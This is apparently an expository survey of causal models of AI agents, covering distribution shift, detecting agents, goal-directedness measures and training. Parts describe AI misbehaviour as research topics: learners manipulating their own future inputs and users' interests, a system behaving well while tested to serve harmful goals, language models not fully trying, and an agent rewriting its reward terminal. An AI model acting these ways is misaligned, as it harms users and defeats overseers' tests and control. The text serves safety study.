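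Machine learning researchers often classify shifts by which probabilities change, and this can hide the same problem. Butler and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X) stable, and label shift as a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X | Y) stable. The change of climate is a label shift. The jammed sensor is neither, because the probability of sun after a reading of "no sun" rises from 0.143 to 0.6. Richens and Everitt use "covariate shift" differently, for an intervention on the features in a diagram where the labels cause the features.

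Butler and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences with an imaginary hospital that adopts another hospital's model for predicting sepsis. The model does badly, and the input data have a different distribution. Investigators reweight the data to correct this, but performance barely improves. They then discover that the hospitals use different monitors, which produce different data for the same patient. The hospital needed to calibrate its measurements, but the input statistics did not show this.

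### Known and unknown shifts

A shift is known if the agent can condition its policy on σ as well as on its usual observations. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and must work out what it implies without first experimenting with random decisions. Known shifts are never harder to handle than unknown ones, because an agent that can handle a shift without being told about it could ignore the extra information.

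*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, by Ceriscioli and Mohan, shows how an agent could infer an unknown shift while it acts. Its causal POMDPs are partially observable Markov decision processes drawn as CIDs, and shifts are interventions on the variables that make up the state. If the agent knows the shift, it can substitute the new mechanisms and solve an ordinary POMDP. If it does not, it keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), which assigns a probability to every combination of a state s and a shift σ, where σ can also be "no shift".

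After the agent takes action a and observes o′, the belief in each combination becomes

b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o′) × [the sum over s of b(s, σ) × P(s′ | s, a; σ)] / P(o′ | a, b)

For each possible shift, the agent predicts the next state using that shift's mechanisms. O(s′, o′) is 1 if the state fits the observation and 0 otherwise, so the agent discards states that do not fit. Dividing by P(o′ | a, b) makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The shift stays the same from one step to the next.

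Suppose the weather is independent from day to day, and the weather reporter initially believes there is a 5% chance that its sensor has jammed at 0. A working sensor reads "no sun" 42% of the time, and a jammed one always does. The reporter gets no feedback on its answers.

| "No sun" readings in a row | Probability that the sensor has jammed | Probability of sun today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.194 |
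| 2 | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| 3 | 0.415 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.430 |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.509 |

On the fifth day, the agent should start to answer "sun". A single reading of "sun" would prove that the sensor had not jammed. The belief has to be joint because the same reading implies a different probability of sun under different shifts. After "no sun", that probability is 0.143 if the sensor works and 0.6 if it has jammed.

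Planning with such a belief could be much harder than ordinary planning. Algorithms for POMDPs rely on the fact that, over a finite number of steps, the value function is piecewise linear and convex. The value function gives the best expected total reward for each belief the agent might have. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that it keeps this shape when the belief also covers unknown shifts:

V(b) = the maximum over i of [the sum over s of ∫ αᵢ(s, σ) b(s, σ) dσ]

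Each αᵢ gives the expected reward of one plan for every combination of state and shift. The plan's overall expected reward is the average of these values weighted by the agent's beliefs, so it is linear in those beliefs. The agent chooses the best plan for its beliefs, so its expected reward is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which is piecewise linear and convex.

We can draw this for the weather reporter on a day when the reading is "no sun". If j is the probability that the sensor has jammed, the answer "sun" is right with probability 0.143 + 0.457j and "no sun" with probability 0.857 − 0.457j. The value function follows the falling line until the two lines cross at j = 0.781, then follows the rising line, which is why the agent changes its answer between the fourth and fifth days.

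If there are finitely many possible shifts, the result follows from the older theorem for ordinary POMDPs, because we can treat the shift as one more hidden variable that never changes. The new proof also covers a continuous range of shifts, but each αᵢ is then a function over the whole range instead of a finite list of numbers, so a program would need some way to represent it. The result does not mean that the agent will eventually identify the shift.

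Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate this last point with a coin. Somebody alters a fair coin, and it then lands heads 75% of the time. One shift that would explain this leaves heads alone and turns half of the tails into heads. Another turns half of the heads into tails and all of the tails into heads. The difference would matter for a coin that originally landed heads 90% of the time, since the first shift would give 95% heads and the second 55%.

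The weather reporter can face a worse version of this problem. Suppose the share of "sun" readings falls from 58% to 14%. The chance of sun may have fallen to 0.05, in which case the agent should always answer "no sun". Or a fault may be turning 76% of "sun" readings into "no sun", in which case it should always answer "sun". If the days are independent and the agent sees only the readings, the readings are equally likely under both explanations, so the agent's relative belief in them will never change. To tell which is true, it needs another source of information, such as an occasional look at the weather.

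### Changes that are not interventions

Richens and Everitt say that interventions on a fixed diagram do not naturally capture selection bias or changes in the set of variables. They also leave out changes of task, meaning changes to the utility function.

If the owners install a second sensor, they do not replace the mechanism of any node in the old diagram. The modeller can represent this change by drawing the second sensor from the start and treating the original environment as one in which the agent cannot see it, but only if they think of the new variable in advance.

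A variable may also keep its name while its meaning changes. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which doctors used to define by signs of inflammation and now define by failing organs, so the same patient might count as a case under only one of the definitions. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code in the international classification until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A more detailed diagram could separate the illness from the recorded diagnosis and treat the new definition as a change in how doctors record the illness. But Butler and colleagues warn that some changes in how institutions work may not fit any formal model.

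Selection bias arises when some cases are more likely than others to appear in the data. Suppose people consult the weather reporter only on days when the sun is shining or the sensor reads "sun". This removes the days with no sun and a correct reading, which make up 36% of all days. On the remaining days, the sun is shining 93.75% of the time, and it is always shining when the sensor reads "no sun". The agent should therefore always answer "sun", although nobody has changed the weather or the sensor. The natural way to draw this is to add a variable for whether somebody asks, with arrows from Y and M, and to consider only the days when somebody does.

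*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows how far we can do without the extra variable. Suppose a car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works, and a mechanic sees only cars that have failed to start. If each part is faulty in 10% of all cars, independently of the other, then 19% of cars fail. Charging every battery would let 90% of all cars start, but only 0.09/0.19 = 47% of the cars the mechanic sees. The mechanic can still use an ordinary causal model of those cars if it includes the dependence between batteries and starters that selection creates.

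Chen and colleagues prove that a construction of this kind works in general, except that the model may give wrong predictions for interventions on variables that affect who or what gets selected. This exception doesn't matter in the car example, because the mechanic charges the battery after the car has failed. In the weather example, both the weather and the reading affect whether people ask. If the sensor jammed at 0, people would ask only on sunny days, so it would be sunny on 100% of the days when they asked, but the ordinary model would still give 93.75%.

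A change of task changes what counts as success but not the environment. If a wrong answer of "sun" scored less than −12.5 points instead of 0, the weather reporter should always answer "no sun", even with a working sensor and the original climate. We could write this as a new mechanism for U, but Richens and Everitt hold the utility function fixed and study only changes to the chance variables.

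### Shifts that the agent causes

In the examples so far, something outside the agent caused each shift. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied shifts that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A news recommender can raise its accuracy by getting better at predicting what its users will click, but also by changing their interests or driving away users who are hard to predict. Such shifts are sometimes desirable. For example, a collision-warning system is meant to prevent crashes, and doing so changes the data it receives.

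Whether a change of this kind is a shift depends on which variables the diagram includes. Suppose that if the weather reporter answers "no sun" today, the staff cover the sensor for the next three days, so that it reads "no sun" throughout. In a diagram of a single day, the covered sensor is an outside intervention, do(M = 0), and the agent's answer affects only its score. In a diagram of all four days, arrows run from today's answer to the later readings, so the cover is an ordinary effect of the agent's decision and no mechanism has changed.

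The best answer differs between the two diagrams. If today's reading is "no sun", the answer "no sun" has a 0.857 probability of being right and "sun" has 0.143, so an agent that cares only about today should answer "no sun". But an uncovered sensor is worth 0.3 more than a covered one on each of the next three days. If only today's answer affects the cover, an agent that maximises its total score should answer "sun", for an expected total of 0.143 + 2.7 = 2.843, compared with 0.857 + 1.8 = 2.657 for "no sun".

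Krueger and colleagues therefore asked which training methods would lead a system to exploit its influence on later inputs, even when the developers meant it to maximise only its immediate score. In one test, a system predicted two random numbers, each with an average of 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first easier to predict in the next round but increased the error in the current round. In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards.

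| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that considers only its current reward should therefore defect every time.

Standard gradient-based training produced this short-sighted behaviour in both tests. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed their current score to improve later ones, even when the method compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a higher reward and to get copied. Q-learning, which estimates the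 value of each action from experience, had a similar problem without any population. In three of the five runs shown, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, although the algorithm gave no weight to future rewards.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" also describes a simple simulation of a news recommender, in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This additional shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Some shift was bound to happen because the simulation assumed that recommendations influence users. The experiment shows how the choice of training method can increase that shift, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect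 on real platforms.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had made. This brought the behaviour close to normal in the two small tests but did not work well in the recommender simulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that before deploying a recommender, designers estimate how it would change users' preferences.

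## What makes something an agent?

When we drew the weather reporter's diagram, we assumed that the answer D was a decision and that the weather and the sensor reading were not. In a real system, it may be unclear which variables are decisions, and mislabelling them can lead to wrong conclusions about what the system is trying to do. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects.

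A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may also happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. The firm is therefore an agent and the rock is not. Someone who observed only one market and one pipe could not see this difference.

### Mechanism variables

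To express this in a graph, Kenton and colleagues give every variable X a mechanism variable X̃, which specifies how X depends on its parents. In the weather reporter, Ỹ is the chance of sun, M̃ is the accuracy of the sensor, Ũ is the scoring rule and D̃ is the policy. Each mechanism variable X̃ has an arrow into X.

Arrows can also run from one mechanism to another. If the owners install a sensor that is right only 10% of the time and let the reporter learn from its score, the reporter will learn to contradict the sensor, so there is an arrow M̃ → D̃. Causal modellers often assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms, because replacing a sensor, for instance, does not change the climate. A graph that includes the mechanisms and the arrows between them is called a mechanised graph. Its mechanisms may form a cycle, since two agents' policies can each depend on the other.

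Changing a mechanism is different from changing a variable on one occasion. The reporter can adapt its policy to a sensor that is bad throughout the learning period, but the policy stays the same if somebody tampers with a single reading after learning has finished.

### Finding the decisions by experiment

In Kenton and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position X matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

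| | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Position matches choice only 25% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An experimenter who did not know which variable was the decision could find out as follows.

1. **Find the arrows.** Hold every variable fixed except two, vary one of them and see whether the other changes. A mouse that learns about either change in the table switches from right to left, so there are arrows Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃.
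2. **Check whether the agent values the variable for itself.** Make the variable's children ignore it, and see whether the policy still responds to its mechanism. U has no children, so the mouse still responds to the location of the cheese. But if its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on its position, it has no reason to respond to the ice. X̃ → D̃ therefore fails this check.
3. **Check whether the response serves a purpose.** Make the children of D ignore D. Once the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, its policy stops responding to the location of the cheese. Ũ → D̃ passes, and Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks terminal.
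4. **Label the variables.** A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. U is therefore a utility, D is a decision and X is a chance variable. If there are several terminal arrows, the decisions and utilities that they connect belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct diagram under certain assumptions. They assume that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism and don't switch between equally good policies for no reason. They also assume that only decisions adapt for a purpose, and that the experimenter can make a variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. Finally, each agent must have its own utility, which its decisions affect. If a human and a robot share a utility, the procedure wrongly identifies them as one agent.

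The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out U, the procedure labels X as the utility, as if the mouse wanted to be in a particular square for its own sake.

In another example, a system that a modeller might treat as one agent contains two. Some reinforcement learning systems consist of a critic, which estimates the reward for each action, and an actor, which picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the critic estimates a reward of 5 for action a and 3 for action b, so the actor picks a. If the environment changes so that a brings a reward of only 1, but the experimenter holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still picks a. If the critic were free to learn, it would lower its estimate for a. The procedure therefore finds two decisions with different utilities. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates,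 and the actor's is the estimated reward of the action it picks.

Paul Christiano pointed out that it seems reasonable to draw only the critic as an agent. In the resulting diagram, the critic's estimates affect its own accuracy directly, which wrongly suggests that the system is not trying to influence its environment. A coarser diagram with a single agent that chooses actions to get reward avoids this mistake and also describes the system correctly.

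### Is a trained system an agent?

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is cold. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

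Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning systems. Suppose training produces a weather reporter with the policy D = M, and the developers then freeze it. If the sensor starts inverting its readings, the frozen reporter keeps repeating them and is right only 10% of the time. If the developers retrained it with the inverted sensor, it would learn to contradict the readings and be right 90% of the time. The training process plus the policy is an agent, but the policy alone is not. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

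A frozen system can sometimes still adapt. A language model with fixed weights may change its answers if the experimenter tells it that the sensor is inverted. If so, it can pass the test without further training, as long as the experimenter tells it about each change.

### Agents as policy oracles

Friedl and colleagues define an agent by its responses to distributional shifts, regardless of how it produces them. Formally, an agent is a policy oracle Γ, which maps any shift σ to the policy Γ(σ) that the agent would follow under σ. The agent is robustly capable if Γ(σ) is optimal for every σ. In practice, one can also ask whether an agent is robustly capable within a smaller set of shifts.

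The following table compares a robustly capable weather reporter with one that always repeats the sensor.

| Shift | Robustly capable oracle's policy | Success rate | Success rate of D = M | Regret of D = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Repeat the sensor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sensor jammed at 0 | Always "sun" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of sun 0.05 | Always "no sun" | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Sensor inverted | Contradict the sensor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

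The two reporters behave identically in the original environment but would respond differently to a shift. A policy describes behaviour in only one environment, so knowing the oracle would require knowing its policy for every shift. No finite series of tests can establish this without further assumptions.

Friedl and colleagues' definition is broader than Kenton and colleagues' in that it doesn't require an agent to adapt. An oracle that returns D = M for every shift fails Kenton and colleagues' test, but it is still a policy oracle, so Friedl and colleagues would call it an agent, although not a robustly capable one. They also say their results apply to systems that are not agents in the ordinary sense, such as an AI that only answers scientific questions.

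Robust capability also depends on the utility function. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather reporter that learns that its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its score depends on the actual wind, as measured at another station, the reporter should rely on its other measurements and on how windy it usually is. If the score depended only on matching the gauge, the reporter should keep answering "no wind", and one that always repeated the gauge's reading would be robustly capable without adapting to anything. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks by assuming that at least some changes in the environment change the best policy. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that a robustly capable agent must have learned a causal model of its environment.

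### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, and it requires the experimenter to say which variables are mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the definition doesn't determine which variables these are. If we model the same mouse without labelling any variable as a mechanism, the procedure finds no agent.

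Their alternative follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it optimises U. To make this precise, MacDermott and colleagues consider each level of expected utility that an agent could attain and find the most random policy that attains it. Randomness here means entropy, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the actual policy π, and compare its predictions with random guessing. The result is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

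MEG_U(π) = the maximum over π′ of E_π[the sum over decisions D of (log π′(D | pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|))]

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies, |dom(D)| is the number of options at D, and the logarithms are natural. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π′(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / [the sum over d′ of exp(β × E[U | d′, s])]

where s is what the agent observes. The number β expresses how strongly the agent favours options with high utility. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the best policy. A negative β favours bad options.

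Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best fit is β = log 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

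For the weather reporter, we can calculate the MEG of two policies in three environments.

| | Original environment | Sensor jammed at 0 | Chance of sun 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sensor | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Always answer "sun" | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Repeating a jammed sensor gets the maximum score even though it is right only 40% of the time, because it is the worst possible policy in that environment, and a policy that reliably minimises utility is as predictable as one that maximises it. Answering "sun" in the cloudy country gets the maximum score for the same reason. MacDermott and colleagues note that such policies could be given a negative score instead. The table also shows that MEG depends on the environment as well as the policy. Always answering "sun" scores almost nothing in the original environment but the maximum after the sensor jams.

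MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function does not change MEG, and that MEG is zero if the decision cannot affect the utility. The maximum possible MEG rises with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

### When the goal is unknown

If we do not know what a system might be pursuing, we can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest value. The class could be all utility functions of a chosen set of variables. For a variable with two values, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or does not care.

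A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which variables we include. If we include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. If we leave out the variable that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

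MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on a cliff and −1 elsewhere. They first varied the share of moves that a policy made at random. As this share rose from 10% to 90%, MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to nearly 0. When they treated the utility function as unknown and used a small neural network to find it, MEG fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

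They then enlarged the goal and measured the best policy for each size.

| Goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for an unknown utility stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the true-reward score. The search can miss the best utility function, so it guarantees only a lower bound. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments.

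### Tests on language models

A system may fail at a task because it is not trying or because it is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

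For example, a model might be able to build an 18 cm tower by making full use of its capabilities, while random choices produce a 15 cm tower on average. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, its score is 2/3. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of the capabilities it has.

The tests used a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. It could measure each block any number of times. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well it could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how good its towers would be if it measured that well throughout. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, and building those towers despite distractions and random errors in execution.

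In March and April 2025, they tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models did not fully use their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not fully use its capabilities.

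The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models are now old. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and taking few measurements could serve that goal instead.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Its moves were less often optimal in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The model was also drawn to objects that looked useful but weren't. When a maze contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs.

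*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (May 2026) examines the plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini explicitly mentioned the final goal in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns with such a mention and 4.1 on other turns. This is weak evidence that stating the goal helps, because Gemini mentioned it more often when it already held many territories. A model can also pursue a goal without writing it down.

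### Behaviour and inner workings

These measures mostly describe what a system does, and the same behaviour can have different causes. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with harmful goals might behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. A system can also fail while pursuing the intended goal if it is wrong about its surroundings.

They investigated the second possibility by training small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average across conditions, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. This suggests that many of its errors came from a poor subjective model of the grid, although some of the agreement could be chance, since an open grid often allows more than one optimal move.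 Editing the activations in simple ways did not reliably change the model's moves, so it remains unclear whether the model used the information the probes found.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and the modeller has to decide which goal to test. But Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that behavioural measures have an advantage, because systems with very different internal processes can pursue the same goal. A behavioural measure can ignore these differences, so the same definition applies to a mouse, a neural network or a firm, whereas a probe that detects a goal in one network may miss it in another.

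Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. However, they used only raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues' probes used activations and could recover the goal's approximate location.

Behaviour in a single environment may fit several goals equally well. A weather reporter that repeats its sensor's reading has a MEG of 0.69 both for matching the weather and for matching the sensor. If the sensor jams at "no sun" and the reporter knows it, its answer should depend on which goal it has. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness under interventions, because a system's true goal should still predict its behaviour after a shift.

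## How is training represented?

The first diagram of the weather reporter had an arrow from the weather to the score, so whoever computed the score had to know the weather. Developers often don't have this kind of knowledge. A model of training therefore has to specify what the developers can observe and change, and how their feedback produces a trained agent.

Friedl and colleagues separate the situation the developers face from the choices they make. The situation is a training problem, which consists of a CID of the environment, the set O of variables that the developers observe, and the set S of distributions in which they can train the agent. O always includes the agent's answer D.

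The developers choose a training strategy, which consists of a training objective U, a sampling procedure and an algorithm. The objective may depend only on variables in O. The sampling procedure picks distributions σ from S and policies π for the agent, and records the results in a dataset with rows of the form (σ, π, o, u), where o contains the values of the observed variables and u is the score. The algorithm takes an initial agent Γ₀ and the dataset and returns a trained agent Γ₁.

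Suppose the weather reporter's developers receive the sensor readings but never see the sky. They can train the agent with a working sensor or with one stuck at "no sun".

| Part | In the weather reporter |
|---|---|
| Environment | The diagram with Y, M and D |
| Developers observe (O) | M and D |
| Available distributions (S) | Sensor working; sensor jammed at 0 |
| Training objective (U) | 1 if D = M, 0 otherwise |
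| Sampling procedure | 1,000 days in each distribution, with random answers |
| Initial agent (Γ₀) | Answers at random |
| Algorithm | For each distribution and reading, adopt the answer with the higher average score |

One row might record a working sensor, random answers, a reading of "sun", an answer of "no sun" and a score of 0. The choice of policies matters as well as the choice of distributions. If the agent answered "sun" every day while the developers collected data, no row would show the score for "no sun".

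The trained reporter repeats the sensor in both training distributions. But Γ₁ is a policy oracle, so it also has a policy for every other shift, and the dataset contains no information about those shifts. Suppose the reporter moves to the country where the chance of sun is 0.05. If the training algorithm kept separate records for each distribution, the reporter would answer at random there and be right half the time. If the algorithm pooled its records, the reporter would repeat the sensor and be right 90% of the time.

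Developers who train a large neural network may not know which agent they will get. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. A strategy that trains an agent until it reaches some level of capability is not indifferent between an agent above that level and one below it. Indifference depends on the developers' knowledge, so a strategy can be indifferent even if its algorithm always returns the same agent from the same data.

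### Why the developers cannot score the answer against the weather

The table uses D = M as the objective because D = Y is unavailable. Suppose the sensor reads "sun" and the agent answers "sun" on two days, but the sun is shining on only one. D = Y would score 1 on the sunny day and 0 on the other. The developers see M = 1 and D = 1 on both days, so any function of M and D gives both days the same score. No such function is equivalent to D = Y, so the diagram cannot have an arrow from Y to U.

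There are sixteen ways to assign a score of 0 or 1 to the four combinations of reading and answer. Of these, D = M comes closest to D = Y. The two differ only when the sensor is wrong, which happens 10% of the time whatever the agent answers. With a working sensor, both objectives have the same best policy. With a jammed sensor, D = M rewards answering "no sun" every day, whereas the best answer under D = Y would be "sun".

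Developers who know the probabilities could score each answer by its probability of being correct. After a reading of "sun", they would give 0.931 for "sun" and 0.069 for "no sun". After a reading of "no sun", they would give 0.143 for "sun" and 0.857 for "no sun". This score depends only on M and D, yet with a working sensor its average equals the success rate of any policy the agent follows. If the sensor jams, the score for answering "no sun" after a reading of "no sun" is still 0.857.

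In the original version of the example, the developers ask about temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which they can check against the weather report. They give the agent 1 for a correct answer and hope that what it learns carries over to questions about sunshine. They could also look for more information, such as another station's sunshine records from the training period. If they found such records, O would include Y and they could use D = Y, even if the agent never saw the records. Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

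### Putting feedback in the graph

Friedl and colleagues keep the algorithm outside the diagram, whereas an earlier paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), represents learning inside it. The paper starts from a Markov decision process, in which each reward depends on the state. If the agent does not know how its environment works, the paper adds a variable Θᵀ for the unknown facts about how states change and a variable Θᴿ for those about rewards. Each action has information edges from what happened earlier, including past rewards.

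Learning is then a kind of inference. An agent that has seen which states brought reward can estimate Θᴿ and choose its later actions accordingly. The diagram doesn't need a separate learning algorithm, because its optimal policy already makes the best use of past rewards.

Everitt and colleagues use the same notation for several proposals for building safe AI, so that differences between the proposals appear as different arrows.

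| Framework | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The state and Θᴿ |
| Reward modelling | The state and a model trained on earlier human feedback |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The state and the human's actual preferences |
| Supervised learning | How well the answer matches a label that the answer cannot affect |
| Debate | A human's judgement of two systems' arguments |
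| Iterated distillation and amplification | How well the answer matches one that a human assembles from weaker systems' answers to easier questions |

In both reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent learns what a person wants. Everitt and colleagues represent the person's preferences by a variable Θᴴ. In reward modelling, Θᴴ affects the person's feedback, which affects later rewards. In CIRL, the person and the agent act in the same environment and share a reward that depends directly on Θᴴ. The agent never sees this reward and has to infer Θᴴ from what the person does.

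Suppose a user of the weather reporter plans outdoor weddings and loses 20 points whenever the agent wrongly answers "sun". With a working sensor, this happens 4% of the time if the agent repeats the reading, so repeating it is worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 to the user. Always answering "no sun" is worth 0.4. If the user's feedback never reveals the 20-point loss, the model learned under reward modelling may give 0 for a wrong answer of "sun". Repeating the reading then earns 0.9 and is optimal according to the diagram.

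A CIRL agent that overlooks the same preference will also repeat the sensor's reading. But its utility node still contains the user's real preferences, so its policy has a value of 0.1 and a regret of 0.3. Poor feedback changes the reward itself in reward modelling, but only the agent's information in CIRL. The drawback of CIRL is that it defines success by the user's real preferences, which nobody can give the agent as a training signal.

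### Separate diagrams for learning and planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) represents an agent that learns while it acts. It uses two diagrams because a single one would hide some of the details. The first shows the learning world, which is the environment in which the agent really acts. This diagram includes a record o, and at every step the agent adds to it the previous state, its action and the state that followed. The second shows the planning world, which is a model that the agent builds from this record.

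At each step, a learning function 𝓛 turns the record into a prediction function L = 𝓛(o), which approximates how the environment responds to actions. The agent builds a planning world that starts from the current state s, uses L to predict what will happen and scores the results with a reward function R. It finds the best policy there, π*ₚ, and does the same thing in the learning world:

π(o, s) = π*ₚ(s)

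Suppose the weather reporter knows that the chance of sun is 0.6 and starts with a 20-day record of the weather and the sensor's readings. By bad luck, the sensor was right on only 11 of those days. In the planning world, the sensor is therefore 55% accurate, so the reporter always answers "sun". As the record grows, the estimated accuracy approaches 90% and the reporter starts to repeat the sensor's reading.

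A planning world resembles a subjective model, but designers may make it inaccurate on purpose. For example, Holtman describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. In the example where staff cover the sensor for three days after the reporter answers "no sun", the learning world includes all four days. A reporter with a one-day planning world would still answer "no sun" when the sensor reads "no sun", although answering "sun" would earn it more in total.

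Holtman uses the same method for an agent whose owners can replace its reward function through a terminal. The agent can make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. If the planning world reproduces the terminal accurately, the agent enters the new function. In Holtman's alternative, the planning world scores all future steps with the terminal's current function. The agent then gains nothing by entering a new one, so it makes paperclips.

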